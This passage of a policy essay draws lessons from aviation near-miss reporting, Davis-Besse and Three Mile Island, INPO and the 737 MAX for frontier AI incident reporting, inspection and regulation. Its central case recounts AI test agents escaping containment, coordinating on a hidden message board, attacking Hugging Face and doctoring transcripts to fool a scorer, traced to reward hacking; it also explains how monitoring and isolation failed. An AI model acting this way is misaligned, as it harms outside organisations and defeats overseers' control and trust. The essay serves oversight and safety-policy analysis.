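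Passing on a lesson requires all six steps to work, unlike defence in depth, which needs only one layer to hold. If each step works 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all six work about 26 per cent of the time (0.8⁶).

### Aviation's confidential reports

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was flying through cloud towards Dulles Airport, near Washington. Its crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain. Everyone on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made nearly the same mistake in the same place and discovered it only after landing. According to NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems*, the crew reported it through a new company scheme, and United warned all its pilots. Airlines had no system for passing such warnings to one another.

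The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a national reporting programme in 1975. But pilots had good reason not to report mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, reports that the airline pilots' union told the FAA that another body had to receive the reports. Since April 1976 the reports have gone to NASA, which does research and has no power to punish pilots.

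If a pilot unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it to NASA within 10 days, the FAA may still find that she broke the rule, but it won't fine her or suspend her licence. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, this protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or incompetence, and a pilot can't use it if the FAA has found her in violation during the previous five years. The current policy, the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), also invites reports from controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and anyone else.

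Two analysts screen each report within five working days and can phone the reporter with questions. They then remove everything that could identify her, return the slip that proves she reported, and destroy the original report. If the report describes a hazard, they send an anonymous alert to whoever can deal with it.

By the end of 2023, NASA had received 2,068,784 reports and sent 7,436 alerts, about one for every 278 reports. The resulting changes are often small. In 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X that pilots might misread in bad weather. FAA staff also arranged to correct a mismatch between two charts that showed waiting aircraft circling in different directions. NASA can't order anyone to make a change, and nobody can say which changes prevented a crash. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but aircraft, training and air traffic control have improved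 too.

The reports are much better for finding hazards than for measuring how common those hazards are. NASA warns against treating voluntary reports as a representative sample. Monthly reports rose from about 400 at first to 8,841 in 2023, but flying did not become 22 times more dangerous. Reports fell by 39 per cent between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet.

### The warning from Davis-Besse

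In 1977, Davis-Besse, a new nuclear plant in Ohio, was still working up to full power. Devanney, in *A Little Background*, describes its reactor as nearly identical to the one lost in the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Babcock & Wilcox had supplied both.

On 24 September 1977, a false signal disturbed the water supply to the steam generators at Davis-Besse. Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened to reduce it. The NRC recorded that the valve's control circuit was missing a relay. The valve therefore failed to close, and the reactor lost coolant through it. The operators worked out the problem after about 20 minutes and closed a second valve in the same pipe. The reactor was at about 9 per cent of full power and suffered no damage.

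Eighteen months later, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island. That reactor was close to full power, and more than two hours passed before anyone closed the second valve. At both plants, operators cut back the emergency cooling because an instrument made it look as if the reactor had plenty of water. *TMI operators did what they were trained to do* (Derivan, 2014) defends the Three Mile Island crew. Derivan is unusually well placed to judge them because he was the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse during the earlier event.

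The first steps had worked: the operators detected the fault, and the plant reported it to the NRC within two weeks. In early 1978, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox warned that operators needed more precise instructions, but his warning was lost within the company and never reached the other plants. Relief valves had stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants before the accident, and the company hadn't told its customers about these failures.

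The official safety analysis for Three Mile Island didn't help either, because it left out very small leaks. According to an article from the American Nuclear Society, the designers didn't know that a reactor would respond very differently to a stuck relief valve than to the leaks they had analysed. Davis-Besse had demonstrated this failure mode by 1979, but the crew at Three Mile Island were as unprepared for it as if it had still been unknown.

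### Precursor analysis

Harold Lewis's review of the WASH-1400 study recommended in 1978 that regulators analyse precursors, events that complete part of the path to an accident. The National Academies' *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) dates the resulting NRC programme to the summer of 1979, just after the Three Mile Island accident.

The analyst takes a real event and calculates how likely it was to end in core damage. In the earlier invented example, a pipe leaks once in 1,000 reactor-years, and emergency cooling then fails one time in 100. If a pipe leaks and the cooling works, the event scores 0.01, because that was the chance that the cooling would fail too. If inspectors find that the cooling would not have worked at any time in the past year, the event scores 0.001, the chance of a leak during that year.

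Adding up the scores gives an estimate of the accident rate

F = Σcᵢ / T

where cᵢ is the score of event i and T is the number of reactor-years. Suppose a country has run reactors for 400 reactor-years without an accident, but has had ten events that score 0.01 and twenty that score 0.001. The total is 0.12, so F is 0.0003, or about one accident in 3,300 reactor-years. The rule of three, which ignores near misses, would only show that the rate is probably below one in 133.

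*Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (Minarick and Kukielka, 1982) applied the method to American reactors from 1969 to 1979. The NRC gives the result as 1.7 to 4.5 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years. The Three Mile Island accident, a loss of instruments at Rancho Seco in California, and a cable fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama contributed heavily to this rate. WASH-1400 had estimated about one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, a rate 34 to 90 times lower. The comparison is somewhat unfair to WASH-1400, because the NRC started the programme just after Three Mile Island and then included that accident in the count.

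A score also depends on the analyst's event tree. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* reports that the programme evaluated 63,005 events and conditions from 1969 to 2005. Only 262 scored above one in a million, and three of those scored above one in ten. Most of the other 99.6 per cent were probably harmless. But an early sign of an accident that nobody had modelled would also get a low score, so a low score shouldn't be a reason to discard a report.

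AI developers can't yet do the calculation because they have no agreed event trees or failure rates. They can still keep the records it would require, even of events that seem trivial.

### What OpenAI assumed

In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during tests on ExploitGym, a set of difficult computer-security tasks. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it had trained to be very persistent and never meant to release. It left out the filters it uses for customers because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities. In its first account of the incident, OpenAI (2026) said the tests ran in "a highly isolated environment". The company had chosen the controls based on how it understood the threat at the time, and several of its assumptions were wrong.

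| Assumption | What happened |
|---|---|
| Agents in these tests couldn't use the open internet | Containment failed, and some of them did |
| Each agent would work on its own task alone | About 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files |
| The tasks were solvable | No model had ever given a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks |
| An agent that was stuck would fail its task | Some kept going and tried increasingly risky methods |

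OpenAI had more than six weeks of warning. According to OpenAI's technical report, in late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents getting internet access they shouldn't have had. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test, but those on call advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI repaired the service, blocked some of the routes the agents had used, and restarted the tests on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet the next day.

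The leaders who handled the July repair didn't know about the message board or didn't see why it mattered. They treated the event as a damaged service, so they repaired it. People elsewhere in the company had already seen the behaviour that caused the damage. As at Babcock & Wilcox, the knowledge didn't reach the people who needed it, but this time both groups worked for the same company.

About 700 agents took part in the attack, which lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether its own data was safe. Forlini (2026) stresses in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI learned only a week after the attack that its own agents were responsible. A new security alert on 19 July prompted a search, in which investigators found Hugging Face passwords among the agents'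 files. Hugging Face recognised some of the passwords from its own investigation.

### Monitoring that was switched off

OpenAI already had software that reads a model's step-by-step reasoning and looks for signs of misbehaviour. It used this software mainly to monitor employees' use of coding agents and many of its largest training runs. It didn't monitor these tests, possibly because staff believed the isolation would hold and so saw little reason to add another safeguard.

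OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But the test favours the monitors, because OpenAI had already studied the incident and improved its monitoring. An alert also helps only if staff act on it, and on 27 June they received one but let the tests continue.

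### Two investigations

In its technical report, published on 26 August 2026, OpenAI traced part of the behaviour to training, where some models had earned high scores by getting around the limits of their tasks. The company had therefore unintentionally reinforced this behaviour. During one of the training runs behind the research model, agents increasingly shared data with each other without permission and probed their surroundings.

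The impossible tasks made this worse. The 198 unsolved tasks were 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other task. OpenAI also found that agents took on goals from one another. One agent had doubts about attacking an outside company but went ahead when another posted "GO", while others refused to take part.

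On the same day, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, published a separate report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had said in July that the models were after the test's solutions, but METR found that the agents could already produce these within hours of finding one another. The agents believed that an automated scorer would check how they had got the solutions, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack did not help them.

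This correction changes which fix would work. If the agents had wanted the answers, OpenAI could have prevented a repeat by locking the answers away. But agents that want to deceive a scorer could do so in almost any test, so a developer has to change what training rewards.

METR acknowledges limits to its investigation. Three people spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely on AI agents, which often made mistakes, to read much of the material in about 1,300 very long transcripts. They looked mostly at one week in July. OpenAI set the scope, which excluded the company's own response and planned repairs. It could also remove confidential details, but METR says that nothing important to its conclusions was removed except where its report notes otherwise. Forlini points out that OpenAI's report also omits the instructions that staff gave the agents, so outsiders can't judge how far the wording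 encouraged the agents to keep going.

### The repairs and their first test

OpenAI has added separate layers of isolation and cut back internet access for its research models. It now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or tests. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. After the most serious alerts, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false, and they are expected to pause the work if they can't. OpenAI is also writing clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. It paused some training while it made the first changes.

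OpenAI is training its models to distrust instructions from unknown agents, and rewarding them for reporting a broken task or stopping safely. These changes matter at least as much as the isolation. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) expect that better security alone will not be enough as agents become more capable.

The accidental internet access on 20 September was an early test of the new system. Software detected it within minutes, whereas earlier warnings had led to no action for weeks. Staff then took two and a half hours to pause the work, which would have taken under an hour if they had kept to the 30-minute limit.

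### Incidents at other developers

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in the weeks after OpenAI's incident, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also broken into real systems during testing. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* describes badly configured tests at Anthropic that went back to April. Anthropic disclosed them on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement. The timing suggests that OpenAI's disclosure may have led Anthropic to look harder at its own records.

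The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* adds that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants developers to log such events systematically and investigate the worst ones to find out what the model was trying to do and how training and deployment led to it. It also wants independent researchers to conduct or at least review these investigations.

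Public databases of AI incidents are a poor substitute for such logs because they draw largely on news reports. Suppose chatbots recommend a harmful drug dose to 900 people and journalists report 1 per cent of the cases, while AI agents escape from 20 tests and journalists report half. The database then contains 9 harmful doses and 10 escapes, although the harmful doses were 45 times as common. Researchers could still use the database to find hazards, as with the aviation reports, but they shouldn't use it to set priorities.

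### Legal duties to report

Several governments now require the largest AI developers to report some incidents.

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Death or injury from a loss of control, or from theft of or tampering with a model's weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an authority such as the police |
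| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Largely the same incidents as in California | 72 hours after the developer determines that one has occurred | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| The EU's AI Act, with deadlines from its Code of Practice | Death; serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment; disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breaches | First report within 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for deaths and 15 for other serious harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

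These laws mostly cover accidents, whereas NASA's system mostly collects near misses. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face attack, so under California's law a developer could argue that only the clause about deception might apply. Even that is doubtful, because the agents doctored, or tried to doctor, their transcripts to get past an automated scorer, and OpenAI found little evidence that they were trying to deceive people. The agents' first unauthorised internet access in late May, which was the most useful warning, would probably not have counted.

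The deadlines also start only when the developer learns of the incident, so a company that doesn't monitor its tests can leave an incident unreported for weeks without breaking the law.

A confidential system for reporting near misses would fill part of this gap. An engineer who saw agents passing messages could tell an outside body that has no power to punish her or her employer. Companies now have reason to write down as little as possible. In August, Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena about the attack, and other states told it to preserve documents. Aviation's reporting system suggests a compromise, because its protection does not cover accidents. A developer could get protection for reporting the events of late May and still answer in court for the damage in July.

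The main difficulty is keeping reports anonymous. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a handful of frontier developers, so removing the names from a report may not hide which company it came from. A detailed report could also show criminals how to repeat an attack. The outside body might therefore have to share full details only with developers and publish a general summary. Other developers could then fix the problem, but the public would be less able to check that they had.

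### Failures that come without warnings

People can learn from failures only if they survive the first serious one. If a dangerous event has probability c of ending in disaster and nobody changes anything, an average of (1 − c)/c near misses will come before the first disaster. When c is 1 in 100, the average is 99. When c is 1 in 2, the average is one, and half the time there are none. A good reporting system is therefore most useful for hazards that rarely end in disaster, and it can't replace barriers against hazards that often do.

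A warning also helps only if the next failure resembles the last. United's warning would have helped TWA because both crews approached the same airport over the same mountain. A warning from Davis-Besse would have helped Three Mile Island because the reactors were nearly identical. But frontier developers replace their models every few months, and OpenAI warns that "future incidents may not resemble this one". Teaching a model to give up on impossible tasks may do nothing to prevent misbehavior that has another cause.

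Some lessons from an accident carry over better than others to accidents with different causes. After the TGN1412 trial, researchers began to treat one volunteer at a time, which also protects people from bad reactions other than cytokine storms. Independent layers of isolation and a clear right to stop a test are also lessons of this kind. An investigator can look for them by asking what would have limited the damage if the cause had been different.

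Even these lessons depend on investigators being able to see what happened. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". OpenAI and METR could reconstruct the agents' motives because the agents had written them down in plain language, along with their plans to deceive the scorer. If a later model causes harm without recording its reasons, investigators may be able to work out what it did but not why, and the developer won't know which part of its training to change.

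## Independent inspection and the power to stop work

METR and Redwood Research could correct OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had let them read its records, within limits it set. An outside inspector may notice a hazard the builders have overlooked, but how much she achieves depends on the terms of her access.

To judge the terms of an inspection, it helps to ask who pays the inspector, what she can see, whether she can publish her findings, whether she has the skill to understand what she sees, and who can stop the work if she finds something serious. A council's restaurant inspector does well on all five. Taxpayers pay her, she can open any fridge, the council publishes her score, she knows what unsafe food looks like, and the council can have the kitchen closed. If the restaurant hired her itself, showed her only the dining room and kept her report private, customers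 would learn little from her visit.

### Inspection by other nuclear companies

After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a presidential commission told American nuclear companies to set higher standards for themselves and check that they met them. That December, the companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes staff on loan from other companies. The team spends around two weeks watching operators, maintenance crews and managers at work. INPO then grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

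Once a year, INPO gathers the companies' chief executives in private and shows them how their plants compare. The political scientist Joseph Rees described the effect in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). A chief executive may not follow an argument about valve maintenance, but he understands that his plant ranked near the bottom and that the other executives know it too.

Bad grades also cost companies money, because they jointly own an insurer that requires its members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. After a serious accident at any American reactor, federal law can require the owners of all the other reactors to help pay for the damage. Each company therefore has a financial reason to want the others inspected strictly.

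INPO is funded by the companies it inspects, but a company that dislikes a plant's grade can't hire a more lenient inspector. The inspection teams are skilled and can see almost everything. Their reports are kept from the public, which may make staff more frank but prevents people who live near a plant from checking its grade. INPO can't shut down a reactor, but companies take its warnings more seriously because the federal regulator, the NRC, can.

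INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, and the plant's owner did little in response. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. In January 1988 INPO condemned the company's management in a letter to its directors, and the chairman and the president soon left. Peer pressure seems to have worked much better once the regulator had closed the plant.

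American reactors produced less than 60 per cent of their potential output in 1980 and have produced about 90 per cent since the early 2000s. That suggests fewer breakdowns, but the improvement isn't all due to INPO, because the NRC also tightened its rules and stronger companies bought many of the weaker plants.

The NRC hasn't always used its power. In 2002, workers found that acid had eaten through the thick steel lid of the reactor at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant whose 1977 accident should have warned the operators of Three Mile Island. Only a thin steel lining still held back the pressure. INPO and the NRC had both inspected the plant while the hole was growing. In late 2001, NRC staff had drafted an order to shut the plant down for an inspection by the end of the year, but the agency let it run until February. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the wish to spare the owner expense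 had strongly influenced that decision.

### Boeing's employees as inspectors

Boeing's engineers know far more about a new Boeing aircraft than the regulator, the FAA, does. The FAA therefore lets some of them check designs on its behalf, while Boeing pays their salaries. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX in the 2010s, about 1,500 of its employees did this work, and a few dozen FAA staff oversaw them.

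The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down by tilting the horizontal tail. In the original design, MCAS acted only at high speed and could tilt the tail by 0.6 degrees. After flight tests in 2016, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and let MCAS act at low speed too. The software relied on a single sensor.

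The FAA's engineers had a safety assessment that still gave the old limit. Its training specialists didn't know that MCAS could act at low speed, and agreed to leave it out of the pilots' manual. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had misled those specialists. Boeing also knew of a simulator session in which a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS came on by mistake, and judged the outcome catastrophic. Congressional investigators found that some of the employees acting for the FAA knew about this session, but that nobody had told the agency.

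Boeing had a financial reason to make MCAS look unimportant, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training to move to the MAX. The people with the best access to MCAS and the most skill to assess it worked for Boeing, and the Federal Aviation Administration, which could stop the project, lacked their information.

On 29 October 2018 a false sensor reading triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and all 189 people on board died. The FAA then estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the lifetime of the fleet. It reminded pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in much the same way, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after China, the European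 Union and many other governments had acted. The FAA approved the MAX because it did not know enough about the risk, but ignorance is a weaker excuse for letting it keep flying after the first crash, when the agency had its own estimate of the danger.

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which still lets the FAA delegate certification work to manufacturers, but under stricter rules. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can move the flight controls without the pilot's input, and about any later changes to what they have submitted. The FAA must approve each manufacturer's employee who acts on its behalf, and must review critical new features before it delegates work on them. A company can be fined if its managers interfere with those employees.

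The Act also set up an expert panel, which reported in 2024 that Boeing's managers could still retaliate against the employees who did the FAA's work. In 2025 the FAA nevertheless renewed Boeing's delegated authority for three years. It also let Boeing resume issuing some final certificates for individual MAX aircraft, a power the FAA had taken away in 2019. In 2026, Boeing's employees still do much of the FAA's checking, under tighter rules.

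### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to National Law Review, the agreement describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix the problems it finds. An outside auditor or evaluator also checks the controls. An independent committee of the board reads both sets of reports and makes sure managers act on them.

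The last layer could matter a great deal, since directors can overrule a manager who is eager to launch. But the Accord doesn't specify what the committee must do if an auditor finds a serious problem. It also lets each company choose and pay its own auditor, sets no standard for the auditor's skill, independence or access, and doesn't require companies to publish the reports. The agreement has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding", and it gives nobody outside a company the power to stop its work.

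The Accord says it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time. Until then, its value depends on the contracts each company signs with its assessors.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On 12 September, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would embed evaluators with access close to an employee's. On 16 November, the company announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presented the agreements as support for its commitments under the Accord. The terms in the table come mainly from thezvi and Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026).

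| Assessor | Task | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Check whether models secretly work against OpenAI and whether its monitors would notice | Six people for four months; only agreed models, periods and questions | Two reports, from which OpenAI may redact confidential evidence |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after OpenAI removes confidential details |
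| Transluce | Judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks with selected models, tests, documents and researchers | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Use interpretability tools to monitor and debug training | "Deep access", without a definition | Some findings, though it reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

METR can decide what to investigate within its chosen run, which makes it more independent. It may also assess OpenAI's monitors, but the two sides haven't agreed on the scope. Transluce may return for about eight weeks in 2027 to examine how test results affect decisions to release a model.

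Apollo can talk only to employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches its team, the team must bring in OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who objects that none of the assessors can read Slack, the company's internal chat. She says employees "help you find your blind spots". The Hugging Face attack supports her point, because some OpenAI staff had seen the agents' message board weeks earlier, and an outsider would have had to hear about it from them.

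OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no agreed standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. OpenAI also has a legitimate reason to keep some secrets, since an assessor could reveal a valuable design to a rival. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo because of technical difficulty. An outsider may find it hard to tell whether a request is technically difficult or just inconvenient.

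The rules on publication are better than they first appear. If an engineer tells Apollo that staff ignored an urgent alert, Apollo can't publish the claim unless it can prove it independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. But if OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI has also agreed not to request redactions just because a finding is unfavourable.

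These terms improve on those of an earlier trial. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's monitoring system. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary, and that the two groups couldn't independently reveal what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses in its working safeguards, but the researchers hadn't verified the fixes.

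None of the four contracts covers checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which thezvi calls an evaluator's primary function. The contracts also don't let any assessor stop a training run. If METR finds that the largest run has produced a deceptive model, it can warn OpenAI and perhaps the public, but OpenAI decides whether to continue.

### The dismissed researchers

Inspectors depend on employees who are willing to speak to them. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack.

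OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it also says that its investigation found a breach of trust beyond what they had described, and that the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, the company suspected them of telling an outside safety researcher about its model designs. Its security staff examined their phones and found that some of the three had set their messages to the outsider to disappear.

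The researchers say the reasons were a pretext. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes Balesni as saying he never shared the company's intellectual property. The three say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. In an open letter covered by Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they say they dealt with outside groups in coordination with directors and senior executives.

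The public evidence doesn't show who is right. Disappearing messages could hide a leak, but people also use them for ordinary privacy. OpenAI hasn't published its findings, and withholding them may protect real secrets or hide a weak case.

Even if the dismissals were justified, they could make other employees reluctant to speak to an assessor. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that the letter asked OpenAI to keep its promise on embedded auditors and to set out how staff may work with outside safety groups. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. Its list of approved contacts gives some employees a clear rule, but it gives everyone else a reason to stay silent. Legal protection for whistleblowers would help those people. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds such protection in most of the frontier AI rules it compared, though not in New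 York's RAISE Act.

### Who pays the evaluators

METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it gets free use of their products and needs their permission to study unreleased models. METR acknowledges, in a disclosure quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. It shares an office building with some of their staff, and some of its staff have close friends or partners at the companies. In June, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR (2026), an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, before METR could publish it.

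Other evaluators have more direct commercial interests. Apollo Research announced in January 2026 that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Anthropic's first embedded evaluators came from Accenture, a consulting firm that also helps sell Anthropic's products to businesses, and a harsh report could hurt that business. Anthropic has since promised METR "employee-like access" too, except to secrets such as model designs.

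Paying evaluators from taxes or a levy on every developer would reduce this problem but wouldn't give them enough time. The British government funds its AI Security Institute, which has plenty of technical skill. Yet Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute couldn't properly test the final safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

Private evaluators face the same pressure. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed to a five-day evaluation of GPT-6 Astra and got four working days. A voluntary standard for evaluators says that at least 20 are often necessary. If a tester needs ten working days on average to find a flaw, and is equally likely to find it on any day she is still looking, she has about a 33 per cent chance of finding it within four days (1 − e^(−4/10)) and 86 per cent within 20 (1 − e^(−20/10)).

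An evaluator can refuse to take part or to give an opinion. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* records that Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Anthropic released the model anyway. A refusal would matter more if developers needed an evaluator's approval before launch.

The field is also small, with a few dozen organisations worldwide, so one weak evaluator can affect several developers. ITPro has reported that a single outside testing firm, Irregular, was the source of misconfigurations that led to incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Experts without ties to the industry are hard to find. Robin Bloomfield, a British safety specialist who has worked on nuclear power and AI, told NPR that people with the right skills have usually had some contact with the companies.

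### An INPO for AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body, with the working name Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027, according to thezvi. It could start with some of INPO's methods, such as grading its members and showing the results to their chief executives. These methods don't require a complete list of failure modes, because an experienced engineer can often see that a rival company monitors its models badly without knowing what the monitors will miss.

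However, most nuclear companies in 1979 sold electricity in separate territories, so an inspector visiting from another company had few trade secrets to steal. AI companies compete for the same customers, and an engineer from Google could learn a great deal from two weeks inside OpenAI. The new body could instead hire permanent inspectors and forbid them to join a developer for some years after they leave, but it would have to pay them enough to accept this restriction.

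The companies would also need the pressures that made INPO effective. Members of an AI body could agree to share the cost of any member's accident, but the companies haven't proposed this. No federal regulator has a role like the NRC's either. An agreement between competitors to delay products might also break competition law, though a law requiring the delay would largely remove this problem.

### Making inspection a legal duty

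Illinois requires outside audits of frontier developers. California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, and a company can comply with that rule by reporting that none did. A company subject to an audit requirement must have an outside review, but it may still look for an undemanding auditor unless somebody controls who qualifies.

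Two federal proposals would partly control this. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* describes the Frontier Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House in July 2026. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the draft bill that Anthropic shared with members of Congress.

| | Frontier Act | Anthropic's draft |
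|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Depends on revenue and resources | Those that train very large models and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research |
| Inspectors | Independent organisations with a government licence | Outside evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce |
| Grounds for a stop | An "imminent catastrophic risk" | A foreseeable, near-term risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people |
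| Causes that count | Not limited in WLRN's summary | A biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model escaping control |
| Who decides | The commerce secretary | A federal judge in Washington, if the department asks |

Anthropic's list of causes would leave a gap in the law, like a risk missing from a risk register. Suppose a chatbot encouraged hundreds of vulnerable users in dangerous plans over several months. More than 50 people could be seriously injured, but the government couldn't stop the model under the draft because this cause isn't on the list. The department would also have to convince a judge that the model was dangerous, whereas with a safety case the developer has to argue that it is safe.

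A judge protects companies from an official who wants to punish a political opponent. That risk is serious, and a short deadline for the judge's decision could reduce the delay. The closed list is harder to defend, since Congress could keep the judge and let the department present evidence of any sufficiently serious harm.

Anthropic's draft includes one useful duty that the Accord lacks. Evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to the department within 72 hours, so a company couldn't keep the worst findings to itself. But the draft would override some state laws on outside evaluation, which could weaken the rules in Illinois. Anthropic has agreed to revise it, and the principles Amodei published later would let the government block training as well as release.

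Federal officials may already be stopping models without such a law. The advocacy group ARI (2026) claims that the Trump administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". If so, officials outside the companies have the power to stop work, but developers can't know what to fix and the public can't tell whether safety was the reason.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

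An inspection law must specify which companies or models it covers. Many proposals cover any model whose training used more than a certain amount of computing power, often 10²⁶ mathematical operations. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) instead proposes covering any company that spends a large amount on AI research, for example more than $1 billion a year.

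Some argue that the computing power used to train a model has become a poor guide to how dangerous it is. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many larger ones at mathematics and programming, partly because it worked through a problem before answering. It almost certainly used less computing power than the proposed threshold for regulation. The law could instead cover models that show dangerous abilities, but a developer could then avoid it by not looking for those abilities.

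Here is how the two rules would treat three imaginary developers.

| Developer | Yearly research spending | Operations used to train its new model | Covered at 10²⁶ operations? | Covered at $1 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A leading company with a small but very capable model | $3 billion | 2 × 10²⁵ | No | Yes |
| A research institute with a large but unremarkable model | $200 million | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Yes | No |
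| A small firm that retrains a powerful model others have published | $20 million | 10²³ | No | No |

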